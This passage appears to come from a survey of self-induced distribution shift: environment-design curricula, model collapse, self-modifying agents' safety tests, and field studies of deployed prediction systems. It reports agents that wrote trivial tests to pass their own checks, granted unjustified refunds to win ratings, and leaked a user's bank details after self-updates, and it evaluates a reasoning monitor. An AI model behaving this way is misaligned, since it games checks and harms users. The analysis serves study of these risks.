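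Other training methods may be more robust. Tseng and colleagues mention methods that approximate a Nash equilibrium, one of which has worked for the board game Stratego, and training against a population of different strategies. These methods would have to pass the same kind of test, against an adversary trained after the defence is complete.

### Levels that target the agent's weaknesses

Searching for difficult situations can also reveal an agent's weaknesses. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which, without training an attacker, finds situations where a given agent plays badly. It also discusses MAESTRO, which makes such a search part of training by choosing an opponent and an environment together.

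When the agent has no opponent, this approach is known as unsupervised environment design. Designers specify what can vary, such as the walls of a maze or the friction of a road, and a generator chooses the levels on which the agent trains. Many generators choose levels with high regret, which is the difference between the best possible return on a level and the return the agent gets. Regret is zero on an impossible level, because no agent could do better, and on a level the agent has mastered, so these generators favour levels that can be solved but that the agent has not yet mastered.

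This makes training more efficient, but it also changes the distribution of levels. In *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*, Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022) call this change curriculum-induced covariate shift. The shift does no harm if the agent can observe everything relevant about a level and the generator still includes every kind of level. A driver who can see ice can learn to slow down on it, however often ice appears in training. The shift causes problems when something relevant is hidden, because the agent then has to rely on how common it was in training.

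Suppose each level hides a coin, which lands heads 50% of the time in the world. The agent can bet on heads, earning 1 if it is right and losing 2 if it is wrong, or decline and earn 0. Betting loses 0.5 on average, so the agent should decline.

An agent that always declines has a regret of 1 on every heads level and 0 on every tails level. The generator therefore chooses mostly heads levels. If they make up 90% of training, betting earns 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7 on average, and the agent learns to bet. Its developers would see an average gain of 0.7 per level in training, but the agent would lose an average of 0.5 per level in the world.

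Once the agent always bets, its regret is 0 on heads levels and 2 on tails levels, so the generator switches to tails levels. The agent learns to decline again, and the cycle can repeat. A training curve from one phase would be a poor forecast of the next, even though the real coin has not changed.

### Correcting for the chosen levels

The simplest correction is to reweight the results. Heads levels are too common in training, so each gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. Tails levels are too rare, so each gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5. The average return from betting becomes

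0.9 × 0.56 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 × (−2) = −0.5

which is the correct value. The price is a less precise estimate. With these weights, 1,000 chosen levels are worth about 360 levels drawn from the world, because the estimate depends heavily on the 100 tails levels.

Another option is to let the generator pick everything about the level except the hidden coin, which a fair flip decides. Jiang and colleagues call this naive grounding. It gives the right average, but the generator can no longer give the agent extra practice with rare hidden conditions.

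Their own method, SAMPLR, leaves the generator in control of the levels but corrects what the agent learns from them. Suppose a sign appears on 80% of heads levels and 20% of tails levels:

| What the agent sees | Chance of heads in the world | Average return from betting | Chance of heads in the chosen levels | Average return from betting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | 80% | +0.40 | 97% | +0.92 |
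| No sign | 20% | −1.40 | 69% | +0.08 |

In the real world, the best policy is to bet only when the sign appears. On the chosen levels, betting is profitable either way, so the agent learns to ignore the sign. SAMPLR first lets the agent see whether there is a sign, then replaces the level's coin with an imaginary one. This coin lands heads with the probability that the sign's presence or absence implies in the real world, 80% or 20%, and the agent learns from the result. The generator still controls how often the agent practises with or without a sign, but the agent learns the correct value of betting in both cases.

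This requires knowing how often the coin lands heads in the world, or estimating it from samples. It also requires returning to a given state and continuing with a different coin, which a simulator can allow but a live service with real customers cannot. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) notes that most simulators for reinforcement learning can do this or need only simple changes.

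### Average success and minimax regret

An agent can also aim to do reasonably well on every level, whatever the mix. A minimax-regret policy minimizes the largest regret on any level. In the coin example without a sign, this policy bets on one level in three at random. Its expected regret is 2/3 both on heads levels, where it should always have bet, and on tails levels, where it should never have bet.

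| Policy | Average return if 50% are heads | Average return if 90% are heads | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always decline | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Always bet | −0.5 | 0.7 | 2 |
| Bet one time in three | −0.17 | 0.23 | 0.67 |

Someone who knows the mix of heads and tails can do better than the minimax-regret policy by choosing the best policy for that mix. But the minimax-regret policy's average regret is at most 0.67 for every mix, so the limit would still hold if the agent's own behaviour changed how often each kind of level occurred. This is a rare example of a forecast that covers self-induced shift without requiring an estimate of how strong the feedback is.

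The guarantee covers only the kinds of level that the designers included, and it assumes that the generator and the agent have reached an equilibrium. It also limits regret, not harm, so an agent with little regret will still do badly on a new mix of levels if even the best possible policy does badly there.

SAMPLR combines the two aims. Jiang and colleagues prove that, at equilibrium, the agent's decisions on every level that occurs in the world are within a tolerance ε of the best possible given what it can observe. The generator looks for the levels where the agent falls furthest short, so if the shortfall is at most ε on those levels, it is at most ε on all of them. Training on a random sample of levels gives a weaker guarantee because it limits only the average shortfall. An average shortfall of half a point could come from a shortfall of 50 points on 1% of levels.

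### Hidden fruit and black ice

The first experiment by Jiang and colleagues resembles the coin example. The agent has to pass through up to eight rooms, kicking open locked doors, and then eat either an apple or a banana. The apple is right 70% of the time and earns 3 when it is, while the banana is right the other 30% of the time and earns 10. An agent that reaches the fruit should always choose the banana, because its average return is 3.0, compared with 2.1 for the apple. The apple would be the better choice if it were right more than 77% of the time.

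The baseline method, Prioritized Level Replay, stores levels with high estimated regret and trains the agent on them. As in the coin example, these levels kept switching which fruit was right, and the agent performed worst. Agents trained on random levels saw the correct mix of fruit but struggled to get through the rooms, and their average return levelled off at about 1.0. Agents did best when the generator chose the rooms but the apple's chance of being right was fixed at 70%.

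In the second experiment, the agent drives a racing car on tracks with invisible patches of black ice, where it can neither accelerate nor brake. In the simulated world, ice covers about 6% of the track on average. Jiang and colleagues trained ten agents with each method and tested them on longer, more complex Formula 1 tracks:

| Ice on the test track | Random levels | High estimated regret | High estimated regret, natural ice | SAMPLR |
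|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural mix | 581 | 543 | 618 | 616 |
| 20% | 332 | 323 | 363 | 393 |
| 40% | 95 | 43 | 75 | 195 |
| 60% | −76 | −115 | −79 | −1 |
| 80% | −131 | −151 | −139 | −111 |

SAMPLR and the method with natural ice have almost the same score on the natural mix, but SAMPLR's score is more than twice as high at 40% ice. A developer who compared the two only on the natural mix would have had no reason to expect such a large gap after a shift towards icy conditions. However, SAMPLR used a second, perfect simulator that supplied its imaginary ice with exactly the right probabilities, which may be hard to reproduce in practice.

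The experiment also tested whether selecting levels by estimated regret yields the intended ones. Without a correction, the generator gave the agents less ice than random selection did, although a generator that looks for weaknesses would be expected to choose icy tracks. Jiang and colleagues suggest that regret was higher on tracks without ice because higher returns are possible there. This bias toward too little ice produced the worst agents on every test. It is the opposite of the bias in their opening example, an overcautious driver who sees too much ice.

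A generator usually can't calculate regret, because nobody knows the best possible return on a new level. Prioritized Level Replay estimates regret from errors in the agent's predictions of its reward. Such errors can come from chance as well as from a lack of skill, so a high estimate doesn't guarantee that the agent has anything left to learn. In the coin example, an agent that always bets will mispredict every result, however long it trains, because it can't see the coin.

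A language model that writes its own training problems can run into a similar selection effect. Suppose it writes 1,000 problems and gives wrong answers to 50 of them. It easily solves 900 of the 950 problems with correct answers, so the training system drops those 900 and keeps the problems on which the model disagrees with the answer key. That leaves 50 hard problems and the 50 with wrong answers. The share of problems on which training rewards a wrong answer has risen from 5% to 50%.

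A program that checks the answers would prevent this only if the model can't weaken the checks. Farquhar and colleagues trained a model to write tests for its own code, and it learned to write trivial ones.

SAMPLR's correction relies on a known distribution of conditions that the agent will return to after training. In driving, for example, the chance of black ice does not depend on how the car drives. But if customers send an agent harder jobs because it handled the easy ones well, the distribution of jobs depends on the agent, and correcting towards last year's jobs would prepare it for a mix that its own success has changed.

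## Before-and-after studies of systems that learn from their own output

A model that trains on its own output changes its data directly, whereas customers change an agent's data indirectly when they send it harder jobs. Any error the model makes can become a training example for its successor. Language models already face a version of this problem, because the web contains more and more text that earlier models wrote. The obvious experiment is to test a system, let it learn from its own output, and test it again.

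The best-known result for generative models is model collapse. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, define it as a process in which each generation's output pollutes the next generation's training data, so that later models misrepresent the original data. Models first lose rare cases. Later they converge to a distribution that bears little resemblance to the original, often with much less variety.

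### A bell curve fitted to its own samples

The simplest example of a generative model is a bell curve. Suppose it starts with the correct mean of 0 and variance of 1. In each round, we draw 100 samples from the current curve, fit a new curve to them, and throw the samples away.

The usual fit sets the variance to the average squared distance from the sample mean. This is slightly too low on average, because the points are closer to their own mean than to the true mean. With n samples, the expected variance is (n − 1)/n of the true one. For n = 100, the expected variance shrinks by 1% each round, and after 100 rounds it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of the original.

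Statisticians can correct this bias by dividing by n − 1 instead of n, which keeps the expected variance at 1. But *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) shows that the variance still tends to zero in each run. Each round multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, but the product of such factors tends to shrink. For example, 0.9 and 1.1 average 1, but their product is 0.99. After many rounds, the variance is therefore small in most runs and large enough in a few to keep the average at 1.

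| After 100 rounds of 100 samples | Dividing by n | Dividing by n − 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average variance over many runs | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| Variance in the median run | 0.13 | 0.36 |
| Share of runs with a variance above 1 | 8% | 24% |

After 1,000 rounds with the corrected formula, the average is still 1, but the median is about 0.00004. A correct forecast of the average would be badly wrong about almost every run. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) therefore argues that researchers should define collapse by what happens in a single run, since developers of large models can afford only one.

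The collapse takes roughly n rounds, where n is the number of samples per round, so with a million samples it would take about a million rounds. Suresh and colleagues conclude that forgetting is slow in such simple models, at least for common items. Rare items disappear much sooner. In their model of word frequencies, a word that appears once in a large original corpus has about a 16% chance of surviving ten rounds. A word that appears ten times has an 82% chance, and one that appears 100 times is almost certain to survive.

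Keeping the old samples preserves most of the variance. If each round adds 100 new samples to the pool and fits the curve to the whole pool, the expected variance never falls below 98% of the original, according to a bound in Turgeman and Tirer (2026), *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*. The i-th batch makes up only 1/i of the pool, so its sampling noise adds only about 1/i² as much squared error as the first batch did. Because the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds 1.65, the total squared error stays below about 1.65 times that of the first batch, however many rounds are run.

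### Language models trained on their own text

Shumailov and colleagues tested the idea on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They fine-tuned it on a set of Wikipedia articles, had it write a continuation for every passage, and fine-tuned the next generation on those continuations. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, on real articles.

When each new model trained only on the previous model's output, with none of the original data, perplexity rose. Later generations produced more text to which the first model would have assigned a high probability, along with some that it would never have produced. By the fifth generation, the model continued a passage about medieval church architecture with a remark about translation into more than 100 languages. When every generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, performance got only slightly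 worse. The comparison is imperfect because the runs with original data also trained for ten passes over the data instead of five.

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether it matters if model-generated data replace the earlier training data or are added to them. They trained successive generations of small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. The error on the original stories rose with each generation when models trained only on their predecessor's stories, but stayed the same or fell when they trained on the new stories together with the earlier ones.

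The accumulating models also had more data, which could have explained their advantage. To check, Gerstgrasser and colleagues gave the replacing models equally large sets of purely synthetic stories. Those models still got worse, though more slowly, so keeping the original data does help. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original TinyStories collection, so the experiment shows that keeping a fixed dataset prevents drift away from that dataset, whether or not people wrote it.

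Accumulation worked better for some models than for others. In models that generate molecular structures, the error stayed roughly constant over eight generations, but in a model that generates faces it still rose slowly. The faces lost details such as glasses but kept broad features such as gender.

### Where the dispute stands

Much of the later disagreement is about what counts as collapse. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers (*Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, 2025). In one experiment, an image model's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because the error had increased, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the same result as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse, because the error had stopped increasing.

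Schaeffer and colleagues point out that perplexity in the OPT-125m experiment rose at first, then fell and levelled off at 12.5–50% above the first model's. A forecast that extended the early rise would have been wrong, as would a forecast of no lasting damage.

They conclude that a catastrophic decline is unlikely for leading models, because existing web data remains available after each training run and developers filter their data. They expect models to lose some rare content but don't know how much. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) relays an argument that this loss may affect speakers of less common languages earlier and more severely, because their text is already rare in the training data.

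Other papers are more pessimistic. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites one result that collapse persists when real and synthetic data are mixed, and another that accumulating data only delays it. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as it gets more data. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes recovery as nearly impossible once a model has collapsed.

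These claims can be compatible with the optimistic ones, because a model that stops improving does worse than one trained on real data alone but need not get worse from one generation to the next. This shortfall matters much more to a developer deciding whether to buy more data than to someone forecasting whether next year's model will be useless.

Turgeman and Tirer's result from November 2026 settles the question for bell curves when some real data keep arriving. Developers often can't tell real data from synthetic, so in this model each round's batch is an unlabelled mixture of the two, and the pool keeps everything. The fitted curve converges to the true one exactly when

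Σ (real share of batch t) × (batch t's share of the pool) = ∞

With batches of equal size, the second factor is about 1/t. If 1% of every batch is real data, the sum is roughly 0.01 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), which grows without limit, so the errors eventually disappear. If the share of real data falls in proportion to 1/√t, the sum is finite and some error remains permanently.

Convergence can be slow, however. When less than half of each batch is synthetic, doubling the data halves the squared error of the mean, as it would with only real data, but when 90% is synthetic, halving that error takes about 32 times as much data. The theorem also assumes that the model is a bell curve and that the real distribution never changes, although Turgeman and Tirer report a similar pattern in an image generator.

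A forecast about model collapse therefore has to specify both the quantity being predicted and what happens to the data. For example, "If we keep the original corpus, the average error on it will stay within 10% of today's for five generations" is testable, while "Models that train on synthetic data get worse" is too vague. The evidence so far gives some support for forecasts of the first kind. There is much less evidence about rare content, which average error barely reflects.

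### Agents that change themselves

Unlike these models, an agent that learns from its own work chooses what to keep, so its updates can systematically favour some behaviour. A bell curve fitted to its own samples drifts mostly by chance.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, examined four routes by which agents change: their weights, memory, tools and workflow. They call harmful changes of this kind "misevolution". For three of the routes, they compared safety scores before and after the agent had changed itself:

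| Route | System | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Absolute-Zero, 7-billion-parameter general model | Safe responses to harmful requests | 64.0% | 59.5% |
| Weights | Absolute-Zero, 7-billion-parameter coding model | Refusals to write malicious code | 31.3% | 0.6% |
| Weights | SEAgent, which operates a computer | Unsafe tasks completed | 39.5% | 55.3% |
| Memory | SE-Agent, with a 480-billion-parameter coding model | Refusals to write malicious code | 99.4% | 54.4% |
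| Workflow | AFlow, with a 72-billion-parameter model | Refusals to write malicious code | 36.3% | 5.6% |

Absolute-Zero trains on coding problems that it writes for itself, with a program checking the answers. SE-Agent kept its weights unchanged and only stored strategies from three rounds of ordinary software repairs. AFlow searched for a better way of organising several calls to the same model, and settled on producing three answers and picking the best. The selection step tended to choose the most detailed answer, which could also be the most harmful if the request was for malware.

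The tests of tools had no comparable "before" score. Eight models each had to write a tool for a harmless job and then reuse it where security mattered. On average, the result was unsafe in 65.5% of the 25 cases, ranging from 56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76% for GPT-4o. Each case targeted a known type of vulnerability, so the figure doesn't estimate how often ordinary tools are unsafe. It also doesn't show that reuse made the agents less safe, because the tests didn't compare them with agents that wrote fresh code every time.

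Shao and colleagues also tracked two systems over time. They trained Absolute-Zero models for 200 steps, testing them every ten, and found that safety declined gradually. They then simulated 100 rounds of customer service with an agent that remembered its past conversations. The agent's safety was stable until round 60, when it collapsed. They found in the logs that the agent had granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating. After that, it treated refunds as a way to get high ratings.

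Five consecutive tests of the service agent showed no sign of change, and the sixth showed a collapse that extrapolating from the first five would not have predicted. The evidence is thin because each test used only ten queries. Even if an agent passes all ten, its true failure rate could be as high as 26%. One simulation also isn't enough to show whether such agents usually collapse around round 60, at some other time, or not at all.

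The before-and-after comparisons also don't establish that learning from its own output caused a model's lower safety score after Absolute-Zero's training. Shao and colleagues cite earlier research which found that further training can make a model less safe even when the data are harmless and written by people. A control group of models given the same amount of training on problems written by people would help to separate the effect of self-generated problems from the effect of further training.

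Simple remedies helped, but none restored the original level of safety. When Shao and colleagues told SE-Agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules, its refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. The general Absolute-Zero model's safety score had fallen less, and extra safety training recovered most of that loss, raising the score from 59.5% to 62.75%.

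### SEABench and its frozen twins

*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) paired each self-modifying agent with a frozen twin that had the same model and tasks but could not update itself. The twin is a better control than an earlier test score because harder tasks or a stricter judge would affect both agents, so a difference between them is easier to attribute to the updates.

The agents worked as personal assistants for a fictional user, with access to emails, calendars, and bank and health records. Their weights stayed fixed, but they could change one of three things: their standing instructions, their memory, or their tools and skills. Das and colleagues combined these three with four areas of work and four kinds of harm, such as privacy violations and acting without authorisation, to produce 48 task sequences.

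Each sequence has five tasks during which the agent can update itself, followed by five safety tests with updating switched off. The first five tasks put ordinary pressure on the agent to be faster or more complete, and the agent sees feedback on whether it finished the job but never on safety. The three models (Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT 5.6 Luna) went through 720 safety tests in total.

| | Frozen twins | Self-modifying agents |
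|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 257 of 720 (35.7%) | 340 of 720 (47.2%) |
| Safety failures | 0 of 720 | 316 of 720 (43.9%) |

In one failure, an agent running on Grok 4.3 had given itself a permanent rule to include full insurance numbers in all administrative output. When its user later wanted to tell a friend that she might be late for dinner, the agent's message included her bank account number, balance and several insurance numbers. The agent's frozen twin did not disclose them.

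Agents failed most often when they could change their tools (55.8%), compared with 38.8% for standing instructions and 37.1% for memory. One agent wrote a tool that made hiding sensitive data optional instead of the default. Among the models, Kimi K2.5 failed most often (60.8%) and GPT 5.6 Luna least often (30.0%).

### Why 43.9% is not a forecast

The 720 tests came from a search for failures, so they were not a random sample of what users might ask. Das and colleagues began with 12 candidate safety tests per sequence and kept five that the unmodified agent had completed safely. A language model then rewrote each test up to five times to find a version that the self-modifying agent failed and its twin passed. By the end of this search, the dinner request explicitly asked for member IDs and banking details.

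A search like this can make identical agents look very different. Suppose agents A and B each fail a quarter of the time at random. On any one version of a test, the chance that A fails and B passes is 0.25 × 0.75, or about 19%. A search that tries up to six versions and keeps the first where this happens will find one 71% of the time. If it otherwise keeps a version that B passed, A fails 71% of the final tests and B fails none.

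Unlike this example, SEABench required a separate judge to trace each failure to something the agent had stored, and in cases like the insurance rule the connection is clear. The results are therefore good evidence that harmless-looking updates can cause such failures. But the zero for the twins comes largely from the selection, and 43.9% measures how often the search succeeded. Das and colleagues compare their method to red-teaming and acknowledge that the cases it found may not be representative.

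The 11.5-percentage-point gain in task completion comes from the same selected tests. An agent that discloses everything may also be more likely to complete a request for a full account, so a search for unsafe disclosures could inflate the gain. The gain on ordinary tasks could be larger or smaller.

Das and colleagues also counted failures on every candidate version, including those that the search discarded. The self-modifying agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32.2%), and the twins failed 833 (24.3%). In 514 cases only the self-modifying agent failed, in 242 only the twin failed, and in 591 both failed. The gap on this count is about eight percentage points, compared with the earlier 43.9% against zero.

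This count is more informative because it includes every version tried, not only the successes. In the example with identical agents, A and B would fail equally often on average across all versions, even though the search stopped whenever A failed and B passed. The difference of eight points is therefore evidence that the updates changed the agents' behaviour. But the search still steered the tests towards requests on which the two agents differed, so eight points doesn't estimate the difference in ordinary use either.

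The reported p-values are extremely small, but their calculation assumes that the attempts were independent. The 3,435 attempts came from only 144 combinations of model and task sequence, and many were successive versions of the same request. The p-values therefore provide little information about how consistently the result would recur in newly evolved agents.

The selection also affects a proposed remedy. Das and colleagues built a monitor that reads an agent's reasoning and blocks responses it classifies as dangerous. On 192 held-out Kimi K2.5 cases, it caught 56 of 79 harmful responses and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones, so 84% of its alarms were correct. If only 1% of responses in ordinary use were harmful and the monitor's error rates on harmful and safe responses stayed the same, about 7% of its alarms would be correct.

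### What a forecasting study would need

A study could turn these demonstrations into forecasts by following many self-modifying agents through ordinary work. Researchers would draw tasks from real use without looking at the results, and test each agent and a frozen copy of it on fresh tasks at several times. Before each test, they would record a prediction, such as "after 200 more jobs, this agent will fail between 1% and 4% of new ones", and later count how many came true.

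The agents have to develop independently of one another. A thousand tests of one agent measure that agent accurately, but they give only one example of how a memory can develop. Even 30 agents would be a small sample. If the prediction came true for 27 of them, the 95% interval for the method's coverage would run from about 73% to 98%.

Studies need several time points because a single before-and-after comparison can't distinguish a steady decline from a sudden collapse or an early drop that has already ended. For example, the general Absolute-Zero model's safety score fell by 4.5 points, but the two scores don't show whether the next training period could bring another loss of 4.5 points or none. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) warns that harmful effects can stay latent across sessions, so testing should also continue for some time after an update.

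Comparing a self-modifying agent with its frozen twin misses some kinds of self-induced shift. If customers start sending the agent harder jobs, the twin gets them too, so the comparison doesn't measure the agent's effect on its customers. Measuring that effect would require separate groups of customers, some with agents that update and some with agents that don't. Running two frozen twins would also help, because the difference between their results would show how much of the variation is chance.

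None of these studies meets all the requirements. The closest is *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, which followed agents built on seven models as they stored memories of harmless tasks, testing their safety every 20 steps. Unsafe behaviour rose sharply at first and then levelled off, so a forecast that extended the early trend would have been too high. But safety declined further in longer experiments of more than 800 steps, so a forecast of no further change would also have been wrong.

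The study also controlled for the length of the agent's instructions. GPT-4o carried out 37% of harmful requests on a web-browsing test without stored memories and 51% with them. When neutral instructions of equal length replaced the memories, the rate was 38%, so the content of the memories, and not just the added length, caused the increase.

The researchers made no predictions in advance, and they measured safety with benchmarks of harmful requests instead of a sample of ordinary work. The direction of change depended on what the agents had experienced. Agents that stored memories of refusing harmful requests became safer than agents that stored only completed tasks, but they also began to refuse harmless requests. Forecasting how a deployed agent will change would therefore also require forecasting what its users will request.

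## Observations of deployed prediction systems and agents

A hospital or search engine that deploys a model rarely has an identical counterpart that doesn't use it, so the model's influence is mixed with everything else that changed over the same period. To measure how far the model has shifted its own data, researchers need some way to find out what would have happened without it.

### Clinical warnings that staff act on

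A fall in accuracy doesn't show what would have happened if nobody had acted on the predictions. Suppose a hospital's risk score flags 100 discharged patients and gives each a 40% risk of readmission. If the score is right and nobody acts on it, 40 of them come back. If nurses phone the flagged patients and prevent half of those readmissions, only 20 come back, and the score appears to overstate their risk by a factor of two.

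The score also appears to have become worse at ranking patients. A common measure of ranking is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient who came back had a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who didn't, with ties counting as half. In this example, the AUC falls from 0.70 to 0.61, even though the score hasn't changed and 20 fewer patients come back.

The hospital would see much the same figures if a new drug had halved the flagged patients' risk. Fybish and Susnjak also mention that patients might exaggerate their symptoms to get the extra care. The flagged group would then include healthier people, and its readmission rate would fall even if the phone calls had no effect.

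Retraining without knowing the cause can be harmful. A model trained on the new records will assign these patients a 20% risk. If nurses phone only patients above 30%, the calls stop and the rate goes back to 40%. The hospital could find the cause by withholding calls from a random sample of flagged patients, but those patients probably need the help.

### Dropout scores in Wisconsin

Researchers can use a cutoff to make a comparison without withholding help at random. Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) estimated each pupil's chance of graduating from high school on time and sorted pupils into low, moderate and high risk. In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) studied about 215,000 pupils scored in eighth grade. Nearly 97% of the low-risk group graduated on time, compared with 83% of the moderate-risk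 group and fewer than 70% of the high-risk group.

The scores ranked pupils fairly well but underestimated their chances of graduating. For example, about 80% of white pupils with a predicted chance of about 35% graduated. A successful warning system would produce errors in this direction, but so would a general rise in graduation rates. The 2020–21 model was trained on data from pupils who were in eighth grade between 2011–12 and 2015–16, so the data were at least five years old.

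Perdomo and colleagues used a regression discontinuity design, which compares people just above and just below a cutoff, to isolate the effect of the warnings. DEWS labeled most pupils high-risk if their predicted chance of graduating was below about 75.5%, and moderate-risk if it was slightly higher. Pupils with predicted chances of 75% and 76% are nearly alike and go through school in the same years, so any jump in graduation rates at the cutoff is probably an effect of the label.

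They used only pupils within one percentage point of a cutoff, in districts that looked at the scores at least once a year. Among 1,888 such pupils, the high-risk label raised the graduation rate by an estimated 4.8 percentage points compared with the moderate-risk label, with a 95% interval from −2.0 to 11.6. At the other cutoff, the moderate-risk label raised it by an estimated 2.2 points compared with the low-risk label, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.1. Both intervals include zero, so the labels may have had no effect on graduation.

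The study's sample was too small to be conclusive. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 4.8 points, it would have needed about four times as many pupils near the cutoff. Four years of eighth-graders supplied 1,888 such pupils, so the larger sample would take about 16 years of data. The system ran only from 2012 to 2023, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025).

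Still, the estimates limit how much of the scores' inaccuracy the warnings can explain. The top of the interval is 11.6 points, while the error mentioned above for white pupils with the lowest scores is 45 points. Schools may do more for those pupils than for pupils near the cutoff, but the effect would have to be about four times the top of the interval to explain the whole error.

The AUC was also lower than the early estimate, at 0.80 instead of 0.86. A rough calculation from the three groups' graduation rates suggests that an effect of 4.8 points on every high-risk pupil would lower the AUC by about 0.02, and an effect of 11.6 points by about 0.04. Feedback could therefore explain part of the difference, but probably not all of it.

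A comparison at the cutoff can miss benefits that pupils on both sides share equally, which could arise if teachers respond to the score itself or if the system leads a school to do more for everyone. Perdomo and colleagues therefore also tested whether the scores helped to predict graduation once a model included all the other information about a pupil. They again couldn't rule out that the system had no effect.

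It is also unclear what the schools did with the scores. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* points out that the state neither prescribed how schools should act on them nor systematically recorded what schools did. The small estimate could mean that schools rarely acted on the warnings, or that their help didn't work.

Randomised trials of similar systems also showed little effect. Perdomo and colleagues describe one with 73 schools and about 38,000 pupils in three Midwestern states. After a year, schools with a warning system had slightly less chronic absenteeism, but no fewer suspensions or low grade averages. A two-year trial in 41 schools had similar results.

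About 11% of pupils received the high-risk label, so if the warnings raised their graduation rate by 4.8 percentage points, the state's rate would rise by only about half a point. Such weak feedback is disappointing for the schools, but it means a forecast of the statewide rate could ignore the warnings without much error.

The effect may be small because a pupil's surroundings matter so much. Perdomo and colleagues trained one model on school and district characteristics and another that also used individual records. Of the 11% of pupils ranked most at risk, 68% of those chosen by the first model graduated on time, compared with 61% of those chosen by the second. A warning about one pupil does little to change the district's income or the school's budget, so these characteristics remain useful predictors even if the warning helps that pupil.

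### Crime records that depend on patrols

Police records of offences are less complete than school records of graduation, because officers record some offences only when they witness them. When a model's output determines where officers go, it also affects which offences enter the model's training data.

Suppose two districts each have 1,000 offences a month. Police record 5% of offences in a district without extra patrols and 10% in a district with them. A model sends the extra patrols to whichever district had more recorded crime the month before. In the first month, neither district has extra patrols, and by chance police record 51 offences in district A and 49 in district B. The patrols then go to A, where police record about 100 offences the next month, compared with about 50 in B. A now has about twice as much recorded crime, so the patrols stay there. The model can forecast recorded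 crime accurately every month and still be wrong about how much crime each district has.

Researchers can start such a simulation from a real city's crime records, which makes the starting point realistic, but the result still depends on what they assume about patrols. If patrols also deter half of the offences in A, police there record 10% of the remaining 500, or 50, the same number as in B. The districts then look alike in the records, although A has half as much crime as B. A simulation based on real data can therefore show what would follow from an assumption about patrols, but not whether the assumption is true.

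To get field evidence, police would have to change the patrols. They could randomly choose which of the model's suggested areas receive extra patrols, so that the weather and other outside changes affect both groups equally. They would also need a measure of crime that doesn't depend on where officers are, such as a survey asking residents about crimes against them. In the example with deterrence, a randomised trial that counted only recorded offences would show no difference between A and B, even though the patrols had halved crime in A.

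### Search results and clicks

Search engines are easier to study, because a browser extension can rearrange the results on a user's screen without the company's involvement. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, used one to measure performative power, which is how much a platform can change its users' behaviour by changing its algorithm. For a set of alternative arrangements A and a population of searches Q, it is

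PP = max over a in A of the average over q in Q of E|z₀(q) − z_a(q)|

Here z₀(q) is the outcome of search q under the current arrangement, and z_a(q) is its outcome under alternative a. In this study, the outcome is 1 if the user clicks the result that Google normally puts first, and 0 otherwise.

Nobody can observe the same search under two arrangements, but a randomised experiment can measure the difference in average click rates. This difference is a lower bound on performative power, because opposite changes in individual searches cancel out in the difference but not in performative power, which averages their absolute values. Performative power is easier to measure than the sensitivity in the retraining theorems, because it depends only on a chosen set of alternatives, each of which researchers can try.

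For each search, the extension randomly chose whether to leave the page alone, swap two results, or hide advertisements and shopping boxes. It made the change in about 40 milliseconds, before the page appeared, and kept the same arrangement if the user repeated the search. The experiment ran from September 2023 to January 2024 with 85 participants. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues discarded data from each person's first four days, when people might behave differently because they knew about the study. After this and other exclusions, 45,625 clicks remained, almost all on Google.

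Moving the first result down one place cut its share of clicks from 43% to 24%, and moving it down two places cut it by 27 percentage points. Changes in users' interests or in Google's algorithm can't explain these differences, because the arrangement was random and such changes affected every group.

The effect was larger when several changes were combined. Among searches where Google normally shows a shopping box, showing advertisements and boxes and moving the first result down one place reduced its clicks by 66%. The European Commission fined Google in 2017 for similar conduct, after finding that it had demoted rival shopping-comparison services and promoted its own.

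In every arrangement, whichever result came first got the most clicks on average. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues conclude that all the rankings were close to performatively stable. Ranking results by clicks would usually reproduce whichever of these rankings was already in use. Clicks still depended partly on relevance, since Google's usual first result got more clicks in first place than the other results did there.

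The experiment measured immediate clicks, on the assumption that rearranging one page didn't affect how people used the next. That seems reasonable for occasional small changes that users apparently didn't notice. But if Google permanently showed worse results first, people might learn to scroll further or switch to another search engine, so the long-run effect could be smaller. The researchers also recruited the participants personally, and for a forecast about the general public, the number of participants (85) matters more than the number of clicks (45,625). However, the Commission had reported an effect of similar size for a two-place move in the UK.

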